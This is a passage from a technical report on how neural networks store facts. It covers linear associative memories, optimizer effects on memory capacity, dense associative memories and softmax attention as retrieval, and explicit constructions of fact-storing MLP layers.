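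Training is less smooth when keys overlap. Suppose two facts have different answers, their keys have an inner product of 0.95, and the first fact accounts for three quarters of the examples. The first step changes the second fact's margin in proportion to $0.25 - 0.95 \times 0.75$, which is negative. A large step can therefore make the memory assign high probability to the wrong answer for the rarer fact, which raises the loss sharply. With two or more dimensions, further training still gets both facts right.

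When there are fewer dimensions than facts, even training that reaches the lowest possible loss can produce a matrix that gets the most frequent fact wrong. Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti found such cases with three facts, two dimensions and two answers. In one three-fact case, the error of the matrix with the lowest loss was 27 percentage points higher than that of the best possible matrix. This happens because the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Being very wrong about a few rare facts can therefore increase the loss more than being slightly wrong about a common one. In two dimensions, such cases become the norm when there are many facts. In a simulation with five facts in three dimensions, however, training did favour the most frequent ones.

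The size of the training steps also affects which facts are kept. In simulations by Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti with ten facts in five dimensions and one example per step, large steps stored a new fact at once but often overwrote old ones. Small steps preserved stored facts but took very long to add rare ones. Starting with large steps and shrinking them later worked best. Averaging over a large batch of examples moves the weights back towards frequency weighting, because a common fact then appears many times in one update. Training on one example at a time avoids this but is impractical for large models.

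### Faster optimizers

Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can flatten the weights in other ways. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) compares plain gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimizer that has performed well in training large language models. Any gradient matrix can be split into $d$ directions of different strengths (its singular values), and the most frequent facts dominate the strongest directions. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths nearly equal, which amplifies the weaker signals from rarer facts.

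Their model has random Gaussian embeddings and a different answer for each key. They prove that one step of plain gradient descent on the full data stores about $d^{1/(2\alpha)}$ facts, the same number as frequency weighting and for the same reason. One step of Muon stores about $d^{1+1/(2\alpha)}$, which is $d$ times as many. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, ignoring constants and logarithms, gradient descent stores about 10 facts and Muon about 10,000. Two other analyses, *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) and *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026), consider only cases with no more facts than dimensions, so they cannot show this gain from superposition.

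Muon's advantage over gradient descent shrinks with further training. For $\alpha = 1.5$, the theory predicts that gradient descent stores about $d^{1/3}$, $d^{2/3}$, $d$ and $d^{4/3}$ facts after its first four steps. Muon reaches $d^{4/3}$ on its first step, and both then follow the same path towards $d^2$, with gradient descent three steps behind. The prediction for gradient descent holds only if its step size grows on a schedule that turned out to be numerically unstable.

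The calculation for several steps also makes the simplifying assumption that each stored fact drops out of the gradient completely while every other fact remains at full strength. Kim and colleagues leave the result for the exact updates as a conjecture. Their simulations of exact Muon updates with 250,000 facts mostly agreed with it, except for small $\alpha$ and many steps. In another simulation, with 100,000 facts, both optimizers eventually reached a capacity that grew as $d^2$. In this model, the optimizer therefore affects how quickly a memory fills up much more than how much it finally holds. The failures that Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti found in two dimensions did not prevent this scaling.

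It is less clear how much of this applies to language models, whose embeddings are neither random nor fixed. Even in simulations, Muon lost part of its advantage when the keys varied more in some directions than in others. Kim and colleagues also trained small two-layer transformers to complete pairs of tokens that had appeared earlier in the same prompt. Muon and AdamW, a standard optimizer, did about equally well when all tokens were equally common, and Muon pulled ahead as the frequencies became more uneven. That fits the theory, but the task tests copying from a prompt more than recall of facts from training. The theory also predicted that Muon would need a larger batch than the other optimizers to reach its best accuracy, but it needed a smaller one.

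### The relation before the subject

The parts of a question given to a transformer can differ in frequency even if all the facts are equally common. For example, "capital" appears in a question about every country, while "France" appears only in questions about France. Nichani and colleagues studied how this affects training. Their prompts contain a subject such as "France", a relation such as "capital" and some irrelevant tokens, and each relation has its own set of possible answers.

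"Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories" proves that if subjects far outnumber relations, training passes through a stage in which the model uses the relation and ignores the subject. Asked for the capital of France, the model assigns each capital a probability close to how often it is the answer across all countries. Its most likely answer is a real capital, but usually the wrong one. Later the model learns the subjects as well, and the loss goes to zero.

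The proof covers a single attention layer without softmax, with orthogonal embeddings and equally frequent facts. In an experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, the loss started near $\ln 32 \approx 3.5$, the value for guessing among all 32 answers. It then stayed for a while near $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$, the value for guessing among the eight that fit the relation, before it fell to zero. The theorem would require at least 128 subjects for these sizes, so this plateau also occurs well outside the proof's conditions. It also appeared with ordinary softmax attention and random embeddings.

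Nichani and colleagues call this stage a form of hallucination. It is temporary in their model because the model has room for every fact and trains until it has learned them all. A language model sees some subjects only a few times and may not have room for all of them, so it could remain at this stage for rare subjects. That would be one source of confabulation, but the theorem does not cover this case.

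## Memories with superlinear and exponential capacity

Every fact in a linear memory adds crosstalk to the answers for all the others, even when their keys have little in common. Dense associative memories, also known as modern Hopfield networks, reduce this crosstalk by giving much more weight to stored patterns that closely match the cue. The number of patterns they can retrieve may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Most of them keep a full copy of every pattern, so the space they need then grows exponentially too.

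### A steeper energy function

Hopfield described his network by an energy, a quantity that falls with each update until the network settles. Let $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ be the stored patterns, each a list of $d$ values of $+1$ or $-1$, and let $s$ be the current state of the $d$ neurons. Up to a constant factor, the energy is

$$E(s) = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} (\xi_k^\top s)^2 .$$

The inner product $\xi_k^\top s$ is called the overlap. It equals $d$ if the state matches the pattern exactly, and has magnitude about $\sqrt d$ for an unrelated pattern. Expanding the squares gives the outer-product matrix of the earlier sections, with each pattern as its own key.

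Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, traced the low capacity of this network to the square, which makes the energy fall too slowly as the state approaches a pattern. Several patterns then contribute similar amounts, and their minima merge. They replaced the square with a steeper function $F$, such as $F(x) = x^p$ with $p > 2$:

$$E(s) = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} F(\xi_k^\top s).$$

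For $d = 100$, a perfect match contributes 100 times as much as a typical unrelated pattern if $F$ is a square, and 1,000 times as much if it is a cube.

Their smallest example has three neurons and four patterns. In each pattern, the third value is $+1$ if the first two differ and $-1$ if they are equal. Suppose the first two neurons are both $+1$, so the third should be $-1$. With the right value, the overlaps with the four patterns are 3, −1, −1 and −1. With the wrong value, they are −3, 1, 1 and 1. The squares add up to 12 either way, so Hopfield's energy is the same for both. The cubes add up to 24 for the right value and −24 for the wrong one, so the cubic network answers correctly even though it stores more patterns than it has neurons.

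### From powers to an exponential

The network updates a neuron by setting it to whichever of its two possible values gives the lower energy. This is equivalent to taking a weighted majority of the patterns' values at that neuron, where pattern $k$ has weight $F(x_k+1) - F(x_k-1)$ and $x_k$ is its overlap with the other neurons. For $F(x) = x^p$ the weight is about $2p\,x_k^{p-1}$.

If the state equals a stored pattern, that pattern has a weight of about $2p\,d^{p-1}$. The weights of the others are only about $2p\,d^{(p-1)/2}$ in size, and their contributions have random signs, so their sum grows as $\sqrt n$. The ratio of crosstalk to signal is therefore

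$$\sqrt{\frac{(2p-3)!!\; n}{d^{\,p-1}}},$$

where $(2p-3)!! = 1\cdot3\cdot5\cdots(2p-3)$ comes from the average of a high power of a Gaussian number. For $p = 2$ this is the familiar $\sqrt{n/d}$. Keeping the ratio constant allows $n$ to grow as $d^{\,p-1}$.

If every neuron of a given pattern must be correct, Krotov and Hopfield obtain a limit of $d^{\,p-1}/\big(2(2p-3)!!\,\ln d\big)$ patterns. For $d = 1{,}000$, that is 72 patterns with a square ($p = 2$) and about 24,000 with a cube ($p = 3$). The figure of 36 patterns given earlier for Hopfield's network is lower because it requires all patterns to be free of errors at once. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) proved this growth rate for a closely related model.

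They then took $F(x) = e^x$. An exponential is a sum of all powers, so *Yet another exponential Hopfield model* (2025) calls it unsurprising that capacity grows faster than any power of $d$. Demircigil and colleagues proved that the network can store $e^{\alpha d}$ random patterns for any $\alpha$ below $\tfrac12\ln 2$, or nearly $2^{d/2}$. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) points out that this is the square root of the number of possible states. Random patterns also start to coincide by chance at roughly this number, since $n$ patterns form about $n^2/2$ pairs, each identical with probability $2^{-d}$.

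The network corrects no errors at its maximum capacity, and it can store fewer patterns if it must recover them from damaged cues. For $d = 100$, the formula allows about $10^{15}$ patterns if the cue is perfect, 98 million if a tenth of its values are wrong, and 700 if a quarter are wrong.

The following table compares the three functions on the same random patterns, again for $d = 100$. The cue is a stored pattern with 10 of its 100 values flipped, and the last three columns give the expected share of wrong values after one update.

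| Function $F$ | Weight of a pattern with overlap $x$ | 10 patterns | 200 patterns | 10,000 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (Hopfield) | proportional to $x$ | 0.4% | 29% | 47% |
| Cube | roughly proportional to $x^2$ | 0% | 0.5% | 36% |
| Exponential | proportional to $e^x$ | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 200 patterns, the right one has an overlap of about 79, and the strongest wrong one typically has an overlap of about 27. Under the square, the strongest wrong pattern has a third of the right pattern's weight, and the wrong patterns together outweigh the right one, so the update makes the cue worse. Under the cube, the strongest wrong pattern has about a ninth of the right pattern's weight, and under the exponential it has less than $10^{-22}$ of that weight.

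### Softmax attention as retrieval

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential memory from $\pm1$ to real numbers. Their energy is, up to a constant,

$$E(s) = -\frac1\beta \ln \sum_k e^{\beta\,\xi_k^\top s} + \tfrac12\, s^\top s ,$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply the memory favours the best match, and the last term keeps the state from growing without limit. The update rule that lowers this energy is

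$$s_{\text{new}} = \sum_k a_k\,\xi_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{e^{\beta\,\xi_k^\top s}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\,\xi_j^\top s}} .$$

The softmax function produces the weights $a_k$, which are positive and add up to 1. If one pattern matches the cue clearly better than the rest, its weight is close to 1, and a single update returns it almost exactly. If a few similar patterns match about equally well, the network settles on an average of them. If none stands out, the network settles near the average of all patterns.

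An attention head in a transformer does nearly the same computation. Three learned matrices turn token vectors into queries, keys and values. The head compares the current token's query $q$ with the key $k_j$ of every token it can attend to, and returns

$$\sum_j a_j\, v_j, \qquad a = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{k_1^\top q}{\sqrt d},\, \frac{k_2^\top q}{\sqrt d},\, \dots\right).$$

This is one update with the query as the state, the keys as the stored patterns and $\beta = 1/\sqrt d$, except that the head averages the values instead of the keys. As $\beta$ grows, the head approaches the top-1 retrieval that Barnfield and colleagues studied in linear memories. Real heads often stay far from that limit. Ramsauer and colleagues found that heads in the early layers of trained transformers mostly average over all tokens, while those in higher layers average over smaller groups.

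### Exact limits, and images

The capacity theorem of Ramsauer and colleagues guarantees storage of at least $\sqrt{\epsilon}\;c^{(d-1)/4}$ random patterns of equal length, where $\epsilon$ is the probability of failure and $c$ depends on $\beta$, $d$, $\epsilon$ and the patterns' length. This bound grows exponentially with $d$ but starts very low. In their two worked examples, both with $\epsilon = 0.001$, it is only 7 patterns for $d = 20$ and $c = 3.15$, and 10 for $d = 75$ and $c = 1.37$.

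The true limits are much higher. Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, calculated them for large $d$ with methods from statistical physics. They split the sum inside the logarithm into the term for the pattern to be retrieved and the terms for all the others. Both parts are exponentially large in $d$, so the larger one dominates. If that is the term for the pattern to be retrieved, the energy around the pattern is a bowl with its lowest point at the pattern, and one update gets there.

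With Gaussian patterns of length about $\sqrt d$, the right pattern's overlap with itself is about $d$. Its overlaps with the others have a standard deviation of $\sqrt d$, and the largest of $n$ such overlaps is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}\cdot\sqrt d$. This equals $d$ when $n = e^{d/2}$, which is the exact limit for a typical pattern if $\beta \ge 1$. The same extreme-value estimate set the capacity of a linear memory, but there the crosstalk also grew as $\sqrt n$. With a large enough $\beta$, only the largest of the other overlaps matters, so $n$ enters only through its logarithm.

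Retrieving every pattern is harder than retrieving a typical one, because some Gaussian patterns are unusually short and the network retrieves longer ones instead. For this case Lucibello and Mézard derive a lower bound on capacity that approaches $e^{0.17d}$ for large $\beta$. If all patterns have the same length, the limits for typical patterns and for all patterns coincide and keep rising with $\beta$, but cues must then be very close to the pattern. Far below capacity, cues can be poor. With a million patterns in 1,000 dimensions, a typical cue needs a cosine of only about 0.17 with the right pattern.

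Attention divides dot products by $\sqrt d$, which lowers the limit to about $e^{\sqrt d}$ for vectors of this norm. For a head with $d = 128$, that is about 82,000 random keys instead of $e^{64}$. Training can raise the limit by increasing the norms of the keys and queries.

These results assume random patterns, and images are far from random. Zhao and Tang (2026), in *Phase Kernel Lifts Capacity of Dense Associative Memory*, tested several associative memories on noisy images, allowing one update with $\beta = 1$. The target was 90 per cent successful retrievals. The standard modern Hopfield network missed it with 10 ImageNet photographs, the smallest number they tried, although each photograph had 150,528 dimensions. This is probably because bright images have large inner products with almost any cue. Scaling matters a great deal, at least for the small images of CIFAR-10, where the standard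 network met the target with 870 images once the scores were normalised. Zhao and Tang's method, which transforms the pixels nonlinearly before comparing them, met the target with 500 ImageNet photographs and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

### What exponential capacity costs

The softmax update uses all $n$ patterns, so the memory must store $nd$ numbers and read all of them for every retrieval. A plain list of the patterns would take the same space. The number of patterns per neuron grows exponentially, but the number of patterns per stored number stays at $1/d$.

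*Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks* (Agliari, Barra and colleagues, 2026) shows how much storage exponential capacity requires in a memory that links a cue to a different target, as facts require. With 64 neurons for the cue and 64 for the target, the theory allows about $2.8\times10^{37}$ pairs. Each pair takes 128 bits, so no computer could store them all, and the experiments used layers of around ten neurons. The memory fails when a cue has several targets, because it returns a mixture of them. It also generalises much less well than it recalls stored pairs. On immune-system data, the network recalled stored links between receptors and their targets almost without error but scored only 0.11 on receptors it had not stored. It did equally well on stored requests in everyday language but scored 0.58 on new ones.

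The memory can also be drawn as a network with two layers, one of visible neurons and one of hidden neurons. Kafraj, Krotov and Latham (2026), in *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity*, note that an earlier design of this kind needs a hidden neuron for every memory, so although its capacity is exponential in the number of visible neurons, it is at most linear in the number of hidden ones.

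Their own network has $2^h$ stable states with only $h$ hidden neurons, provided it has far more visible neurons. These states are all the possible combinations of $h$ shared components, so nobody can choose them individually. After training on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, a network with 50 hidden neurons had 57,913 different stable states for them. It reduces each image to a combination of 50 components and rebuilds a recognisable approximation. Its 39,200 connection weights could not hold 60,000 arbitrary images, but this method works because handwritten digits, unlike random facts, have a lot in common.

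### Compressing the patterns into fixed weights

Hopfield's network adds all its patterns into one $d\times d$ matrix instead of storing them separately. The same is possible when $F$ is any power. With $F(x) = x^3$, the patterns add up to a three-dimensional array of $d^3$ numbers. If half a per cent of the values may be wrong, the cubic network stores about $0.05d^2$ patterns of $d$ bits each, or about $0.05d^3$ bits in total. Many entries of the array are equal by symmetry, and counting those only once gives about 0.3 bits per number, the same as for Hopfield's matrix. The cubic network therefore stores more patterns only because its array is larger.

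An exponential would need an infinite series of such arrays. Hoover, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Associative Memory Through the Lens of Random Features*, approximate it with a fixed random map $\varphi$ that turns a vector of $d$ numbers into one of $Y$ numbers. They choose the map so that $\varphi(\xi_k)^\top\varphi(s)$ is close to the exponential weight of pattern $k$. The sum over patterns then needs only one stored vector:

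$$\sum_k \varphi(\xi_k)^\top \varphi(s) = T^\top \varphi(s), \qquad T = \sum_k \varphi(\xi_k).$$

Each new pattern is stored by adding its features to $T$, much as a linear memory adds an outer product to $W$, and $T$ stays the same size. The random map takes up almost no space because a computer can regenerate it from a short seed.

The approximation reduces accuracy. Its error shrinks only as $\sqrt{d/Y}$, so halving it takes four times as many features, and the general error bound rises with the number of patterns and with $\beta$. In tests with 500 random patterns, increasing $\beta$ from 10 to 50 made the error in the energy about 100 times larger near stored patterns. When $\beta$ was at least 40 and $d$ at least 100, the results were almost random, and adding features within the limits of the hardware no longer helped. This is a problem because suppressing crosstalk requires a large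 $\beta$. In one successful demonstration, Hoover and colleagues stored 20 small colour images in 200,000 numbers instead of 245,760, a saving of about 20 per cent.

Better features could improve on this, but the counting argument from the start of the report still applies. A set of $n$ random patterns of $\pm1$ contains $nd$ bits, and $T$ must have room for them, so no memory of fixed size can hold exponentially many patterns.

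### Tokens in a context and facts in weights

Attention stores its context explicitly. While a transformer processes a text, each head keeps a key and a value for every token, which for a million tokens and $d = 128$ comes to 256 million numbers. However, short keys are enough to distinguish a very large number of tokens. For random keys, the limits of Lucibello and Mézard imply that a million tokens need only about 28 dimensions without the division by $\sqrt d$, or about 190 with it. The size of the stored context is therefore likely to become a problem long before crosstalk does.

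Facts learned in training, by contrast, are stored in weights that have a fixed size and keep no separate copy of each fact. A linear memory with $d = 1{,}000$ holds about 46,500 facts in a million weights. To hold the same facts, a softmax memory would need 46.5 million numbers for the keys alone, so it stores far fewer facts per number. The comparison is rough, because the softmax memory restores whole patterns, while the linear memory chooses from a list.

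Krotov and Hopfield showed that one update of a dense memory is equivalent to a network with a single hidden layer, where each hidden neuron holds one pattern and the activation function is the derivative of $F$. If $F(x) = x^2$ for positive $x$ and zero otherwise, the activation function is the ReLU. An MLP layer used this way is the one-fact-per-neuron memory from the start of the report. If facts share neurons instead, the activation function has to limit the crosstalk between them.

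## Storing facts in nonlinear and gated layers

Giving every fact its own neuron eliminates crosstalk but takes thousands of parameters per fact. Since 2024, researchers have found explicit constructions that spread the facts over all the neurons of an MLP layer, and the best come within about a factor of ten of the capacity that training achieves.

### One neuron for each fact

Geva and colleagues proposed that each neuron is one memory, and this view leads directly to a working design. Row $i$ of $A$ is the key of fact $i$, column $i$ of $B$ is its value, and each neuron subtracts 0.5 from its input before applying the ReLU. When the input is the key for France, the France neuron receives 1 and outputs 0.5. The other neurons receive only the small overlaps between their keys and France's, so they stay off. The layer's output is half the vector for Paris, with no contribution from other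 capitals.

Top-1 retrieval does not need such a clean output, and producing one takes many parameters. Each neuron has $2d$ weights, so for $d = 4{,}096$ a 15.6-bit fact uses 8,192 parameters. That is about 0.002 bits per parameter, compared with 0.72 for the best linear memory.

Wasteful designs still appear in theoretical work because they are easy to analyse. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer, or 300,000 neurons for 1,000 subjects and 100 answers. Overlapping embeddings would allow a much smaller layer, according to the paper.

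Measurements in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* also suggest that a trained model does not keep one fact per neuron. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. These patterns, such as text ending in "substitutes" or text about TV shows, were typically much broader than a single fact. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every neuron in it. Examining only the 25 strongest inputs misses a neuron's weaker responses, where facts that share the neuron would appear.

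### Random neurons and a polynomial similarity

Nichani and colleagues start from the opposite extreme. Every row $w_i$ of $A$ is random, so no neuron belongs to any fact, and the facts go into $B$. The column of $B$ for neuron $i$ adds up the values of all $n$ facts, each multiplied by a number that depends on the neuron's reading of that fact's key:

$$b_i = \frac1m \sum_{x} h_k(w_i^\top e_x)\, u_{f(x)} .$$

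Here $h_k$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree $k$. These polynomials are useful because the average of $h_k(w^\top a)\,\sigma(w^\top b)$ over random $w$ is a constant times $(a^\top b)^k$, if $a$ and $b$ have length 1. With many neurons, the output for the key $e_x$ is therefore close to a multiple of

$$\sum_{x'} (e_{x'}^\top e_x)^k\, u_{f(x')} .$$

This is the outer-product memory with the similarity between keys raised to the power $k$, as in dense associative memories. Two random keys in 100 dimensions have an inner product of about 0.1, and its fourth power is only 0.0001.

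The capacity gained from a higher power is limited because $m$ neurons only approximate the average. The error is about $1/\sqrt m$ for each pair of keys. The small overlap between values reduces its effect on a score to about $1/\sqrt{md}$, and $n$ such errors with random signs add up to about $\sqrt{n/(md)}$. In the proof, the variance of the margin therefore has terms of order $1/d$, $n/d^{k+1}$ and $n/(md)$. The $n/d^{k+1}$ term is the crosstalk of an infinitely wide layer, and it is negligible for large enough $k$. The layer then retrieves every fact if $md$ exceeds $n$ by a factor of a certain power of $\log n$.

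The formal version of the theorem stores the facts in a second linear function of the input instead of in $B$. Neuron $i$ contributes $(q_i^\top x)\,\sigma'(w_i^\top x)\,v_i$, where $w_i$ and $v_i$ are random and $q_i$ holds the facts. This is a gated layer, although Nichani and colleagues use it only to approximate an ungated one.

The high power of the logarithm makes the guarantee very weak. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, put the requirement at about $n(\log n)^{12}$ parameters. This exceeds the counting bound by a factor of $(\log n)^{11}$, which is more than a billion for 1,000 facts. But when Nichani and colleagues trained ReLU layers to recall at least 99 per cent of the facts, $md$ had to grow only as $n\log n$.

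### A short code for each answer

Dugan and colleagues proved that a gated layer can reach $n\log n$ if its target is a short code for the answer rather than the answer's full $d$ coordinates. Choosing among $V$ answers takes only $\log_2 V$ bits, so a code of $p$ numbers can identify the answer if $p$ is proportional to $\log V$. An encoder turns each key into the code of its answer, and a decoder expands the code to $d$ coordinates.

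In their simplest encoder, the gate selects one neuron for each key. Suppose every key has a 1 in position $i$, a −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, where $i$ and $j$ depend on the key. A ReLU applied to the key removes the −1, so only neuron $i$ stays on. The linear part of that neuron computes $A_{ii} - A_{ij}$, which equals $h(i,j)$ if we set $A_{ii} = 0$ and $A_{ij} = -h(i,j)$. Because the gate selects row $i$ of $A$ and the linear part selects column $j$, $d$ neurons can store $d(d-1)$ arbitrary numbers.

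For general keys, the construction uses a random gate matrix $G$ and then solves for $A$. With $G$ fixed, the output depends linearly on the entries of $A$, so each fact gives one linear equation. An encoder with $h$ neurons has $hd$ unknowns, and for almost every set of keys a solution exists when $hd \ge n$. Storing one number per fact therefore takes about $2n$ parameters, counting both $A$ and $G$, and storing a code of $p$ numbers per fact takes about $2pn$. Without the short code, the encoder would have to produce all $d$ coordinates, and the layer would be as wasteful as one with a neuron for every fact.

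The decoder is a random matrix $D$ with $d$ rows and $p$ columns, and the code for an answer is $D^\top u$, where $u$ is a good output for that answer. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection to a few dimensions roughly preserves inner products, so the right answer still scores highest. Multiplying $D$ by the last matrix of the encoder gives a single matrix $B$, so the encoder and decoder together form an ordinary gated MLP layer.

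The necessary length of the code depends on how crowded the answers are. The best output for an answer is not always the answer's own vector. If one answer is $v$ and the only other is $2v$, the output $v$ retrieves the wrong one, while $-v$ retrieves the right one. Dugan and colleagues define the decodability $\rho$ of a set of answers $v_1, \dots, v_V$ as the smallest margin that remains when every answer has its best output:

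$$\rho = \min_i\; \max_{\|u\|=1}\; \min_{j\ne i}\; \frac{(v_i - v_j)^\top u}{\|v_i - v_j\|}.$$

For many orthogonal answers of equal length, $\rho$ is about 0.71. It drops to zero or below if one answer is a weighted average of others, because no output can then retrieve it. The construction needs about $n\log V/\rho^2$ parameters, so halving $\rho$ quadruples that number.

In their experiments, $\rho$ predicted the necessary size of both constructed and trained layers with an $R^2$ above 0.97. The largest cosine between any two answers, a more obvious measure of crowding, hardly predicted the size of trained layers ($R^2 \approx 0.10$). On random embeddings, the construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than that of Nichani and colleagues, but still about 20 times as many as a trained layer. When Dugan and colleagues found the encoder and decoder by gradient descent instead, they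 needed only about 4 times as many parameters as a trained layer. Most of the gap therefore came from the formulas for the weights, not from the short code.

### The layer as an outer-product memory

Garcia and colleagues showed that any MLP layer can take the form of an outer-product memory. Write $\varphi(x)$ for the $m$ numbers that the hidden neurons produce for the input $x$, so that the layer computes $B\varphi(x)$. Take any $n$ inputs $x_i$, and let $y_i$ be the layer's own outputs for them. Then, for every input $z$,

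$$B\varphi(z) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\;\varphi(x_i)^\top\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\varphi(z), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi(x_i)\varphi(x_i)^\top .$$

Since $y_i = B\varphi(x_i)$, the sum of outer products $\frac1n\sum_i y_i\,\varphi(x_i)^\top$ equals $B\hat\Sigma$, and the inverse cancels $\hat\Sigma$. The proof requires only that $\hat\Sigma$ be invertible, which takes at least $m$ inputs.

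This identity reduces designing a fact-storing layer to choosing a similarity between keys. But it also holds for a layer with random weights and for inputs unrelated to facts, so it can't show that training stores facts in this way.

Garcia and colleagues draw $A$ and $G$ at random and leave out the activation function, so that $\varphi(x) = Ax \odot Gx$. They set $B$ to the sum of the outer products $v\,\varphi(k)^\top$ over all key-value pairs $(k, v)$. With suitable scaling, the resulting similarity $\varphi(k)^\top\varphi(z)$ averages $(k^\top z)^2$.

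Storing 1,000 facts in 100 dimensions overloaded the plain linear memory. For the same facts, squaring reduces the similarity between two keys from about 0.1 to about 0.01, but with $m = 400$ neurons the random error of 0.05 cancels much of this gain. The crosstalk in a score has a standard deviation of about 0.17, roughly half that of the linear memory. The highest-scoring wrong answer typically scores about 0.66 and the right answer about 1, so the layer retrieves most of the facts. But it has 120,000 parameters, compared with 10,000 for the linear memory.

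For random keys and values, Garcia and colleagues prove that the smallest margin over all facts and competitors is at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{n\log n}{md}}$$

for some constant $C$. The margin is positive once $md$ exceeds $C^2 n\log n$, so the number of parameters grows at the rate of the counting bound. They also show that no similarity built from $m$ features could do better, apart from logarithmic factors. These results count parameters. If each parameter has limited precision, the proof needs an extra factor of $\log n$ in the total number of bits.

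Clustered embeddings reduce the margin. If the keys overlap more than random ones, a question activates more of the wrong facts. If the values overlap more, those facts add more to the scores of wrong answers. The margin shrinks most when both happen for the same facts. For example, the keys for Slovakia and Slovenia may be similar, and so may the vectors for Bratislava and Ljubljana. Garcia and colleagues give each of these three effects a penalty factor that multiplies the crosstalk. The number of parameters grows with the square of these factors, so if the crosstalk doubles, the layer needs four times as many parameters.

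Their most efficient version departs from the simple recipe by computing $A$ and $G$ from the facts by least squares and correcting $B$ with the inverse of $\hat\Sigma$. In tests with up to 16,384 facts and random embeddings, this version needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the construction of Nichani and colleagues, but 6 to 10 times as many as a layer trained by gradient descent. When Garcia and colleagues stretched the keys and values along one direction, it needed 4 to 8 times as many parameters as a trained layer.

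Garcia and colleagues also tried embeddings from a real language model, the small Qwen3-0.6B. They recorded the inputs and outputs of the model's middle MLP layer for 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and treated random samples of these pairs as facts. A version with random $A$ and $G$ and the corrected $B$ stored up to 16,384 pairs, and its size again grew as $n\log n$. The clustering of real embeddings did not change the growth rate. The test does not show how Qwen's own layer stores facts, since the pairs came from arbitrary tokens and they built the storage layer themselves.

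### When attention delivers a noisy key

All these capacities assume that the layer receives exactly the key it stored. In a transformer, the key comes from attention, which averages over tokens and rarely ignores the irrelevant ones completely. If a head gives 10 per cent of its weight to one unrelated token, it shifts a key of length 1 by about 0.14. Such a shift may cause the layer to recall a fact incorrectly if the fact has a tiny positive margin.

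Garcia and colleagues tested this with sequences that contained one key among 18 junk tokens. They trained an attention layer to pick out the key, froze it, and added MLP layers of different widths that they had trained separately on 2,048 facts. The MLP layer alone recalled every fact at widths where the complete transformer still made errors. The transformer reached full accuracy only at larger widths, where the smallest margin was well above zero. In other experiments, the margin fell in proportion to the size of the disturbance, and attention became noisier as the number of junk tokens grew.

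The training loss matters for the same reason. Garcia and colleagues tested MLP layers on 16,384 books and their authors. A layer trained with the usual language-model loss, which rewards ranking the right author first, recalled every author when tested alone, but the transformer containing it recalled only about 90 per cent. When they instead trained the layer to reproduce each author's whole vector, the transformer recalled 99.8 per cent.

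In theory, a layer can tolerate less noise as it stores more facts. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit as $\sqrt{d/(n\log n)}$, up to a constant. For 2,048 facts in 128 dimensions, this is about 0.09. If the noise stays below the limit, a transformer block can store facts at the same rate as an MLP layer alone.

Dugan and colleagues had already found a tradeoff between a layer's capacity and how easily a transformer can use it. They spread out crowded answers with a transformation called whitening, which made their constructed layers up to 32 times smaller. The layer then has to undo the transformation, which makes its output more sensitive to small changes in the input. Layers with stronger whitening stored more facts, but the transformer around them retrieved a smaller share of those facts. They suspected that sensitive layers make the transformer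 harder to train. Noisy keys are another possible explanation, and both may be right.

These transformers also differ from ordinary ones in that both groups removed the residual connection, which lets information bypass a layer, and froze some of the attention weights. To check that the facts came from the MLP layer, they replaced it after training with a layer that held different facts and saw whether the answers changed accordingly, which worked only after those modifications. Under this test, the best construction of Garcia and colleagues needed at most three times as many parameters as a trained MLP layer. When they required only correct answers on the original facts, the same MLP layers supported two to eight times as many facts, probably because attention had learned some of them.

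### What the nonlinearity adds

The number of parameters needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts in both linear and nonlinear memories. The table gives this number for $n$ facts with $n$ possible answers, ignoring constant factors, and lists which matrix holds the facts. In the gated layers, $A$ computes the linear reading, $G$ sets the gate and $B$ produces the output.

| Memory | Matrix that holds the facts | Parameters |
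|---|---|---|
| One neuron per fact | $A$ and $B$ | $dn$ |
| Best linear memory | $W$ | $n\log n$ |
| Nichani and colleagues | $A$ | $n(\log n)^{12}$ |
| Dugan and colleagues | $A$ | $n\log n/\rho^2$ |
| Garcia and colleagues, simple recipe | $B$ | $n\log n$, times the squared penalties |

Trained nonlinear layers store more bits per parameter than linear ones, at least on a small scale. Liu (2026), in *Memory 2*, trained networks to assign one of ten random labels to each of many random inputs with ten coordinates. A linear layer stored about 1 bit per parameter and a two-layer MLP about 2.4. Liu calculated the bits from the final loss, which counts partial knowledge, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 0.72 bits for perfect top-1 retrieval.

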